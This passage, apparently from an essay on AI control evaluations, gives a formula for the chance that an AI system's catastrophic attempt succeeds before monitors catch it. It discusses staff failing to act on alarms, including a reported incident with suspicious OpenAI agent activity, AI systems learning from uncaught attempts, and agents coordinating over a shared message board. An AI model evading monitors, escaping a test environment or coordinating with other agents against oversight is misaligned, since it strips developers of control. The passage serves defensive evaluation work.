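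An alarm should count as detection only if someone understands it and acts. The 2024 framework estimates the chance that an AI system succeeds in causing a catastrophe before anyone catches it:

P(success comes first) = P(success) ÷ [P(success) + P(caught)]

Both probabilities on the right side of the formula are per attempt. If an attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and monitors flag 45 percent of attempts, the formula gives 10 percent. If staff recognise only a third of those alarms as real attempts, the result rises to 25 percent. In June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to the company's agents and let the evaluation continue, so a drill that tested only the monitor would not have revealed the problem.

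The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that the developer shuts everything down after catching one. Clymer and colleagues warn that an AI system may learn from uncaught attempts, and suggest giving it practice attempts before measuring its success. OpenAI's agents could also learn from one another through their shared message board, so a realistic drill would allow for that.

A developer could report what would happen if a boundary failed. For a test environment, it could report what the model does in a simulation with the connection left open, and whether it stops when it reaches something that looks real. For weights, it could report what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards and retrains it for harmful tasks. It could also rerun the misuse simulation without the option of restricting access, and report how long the risk then stays below the threshold.
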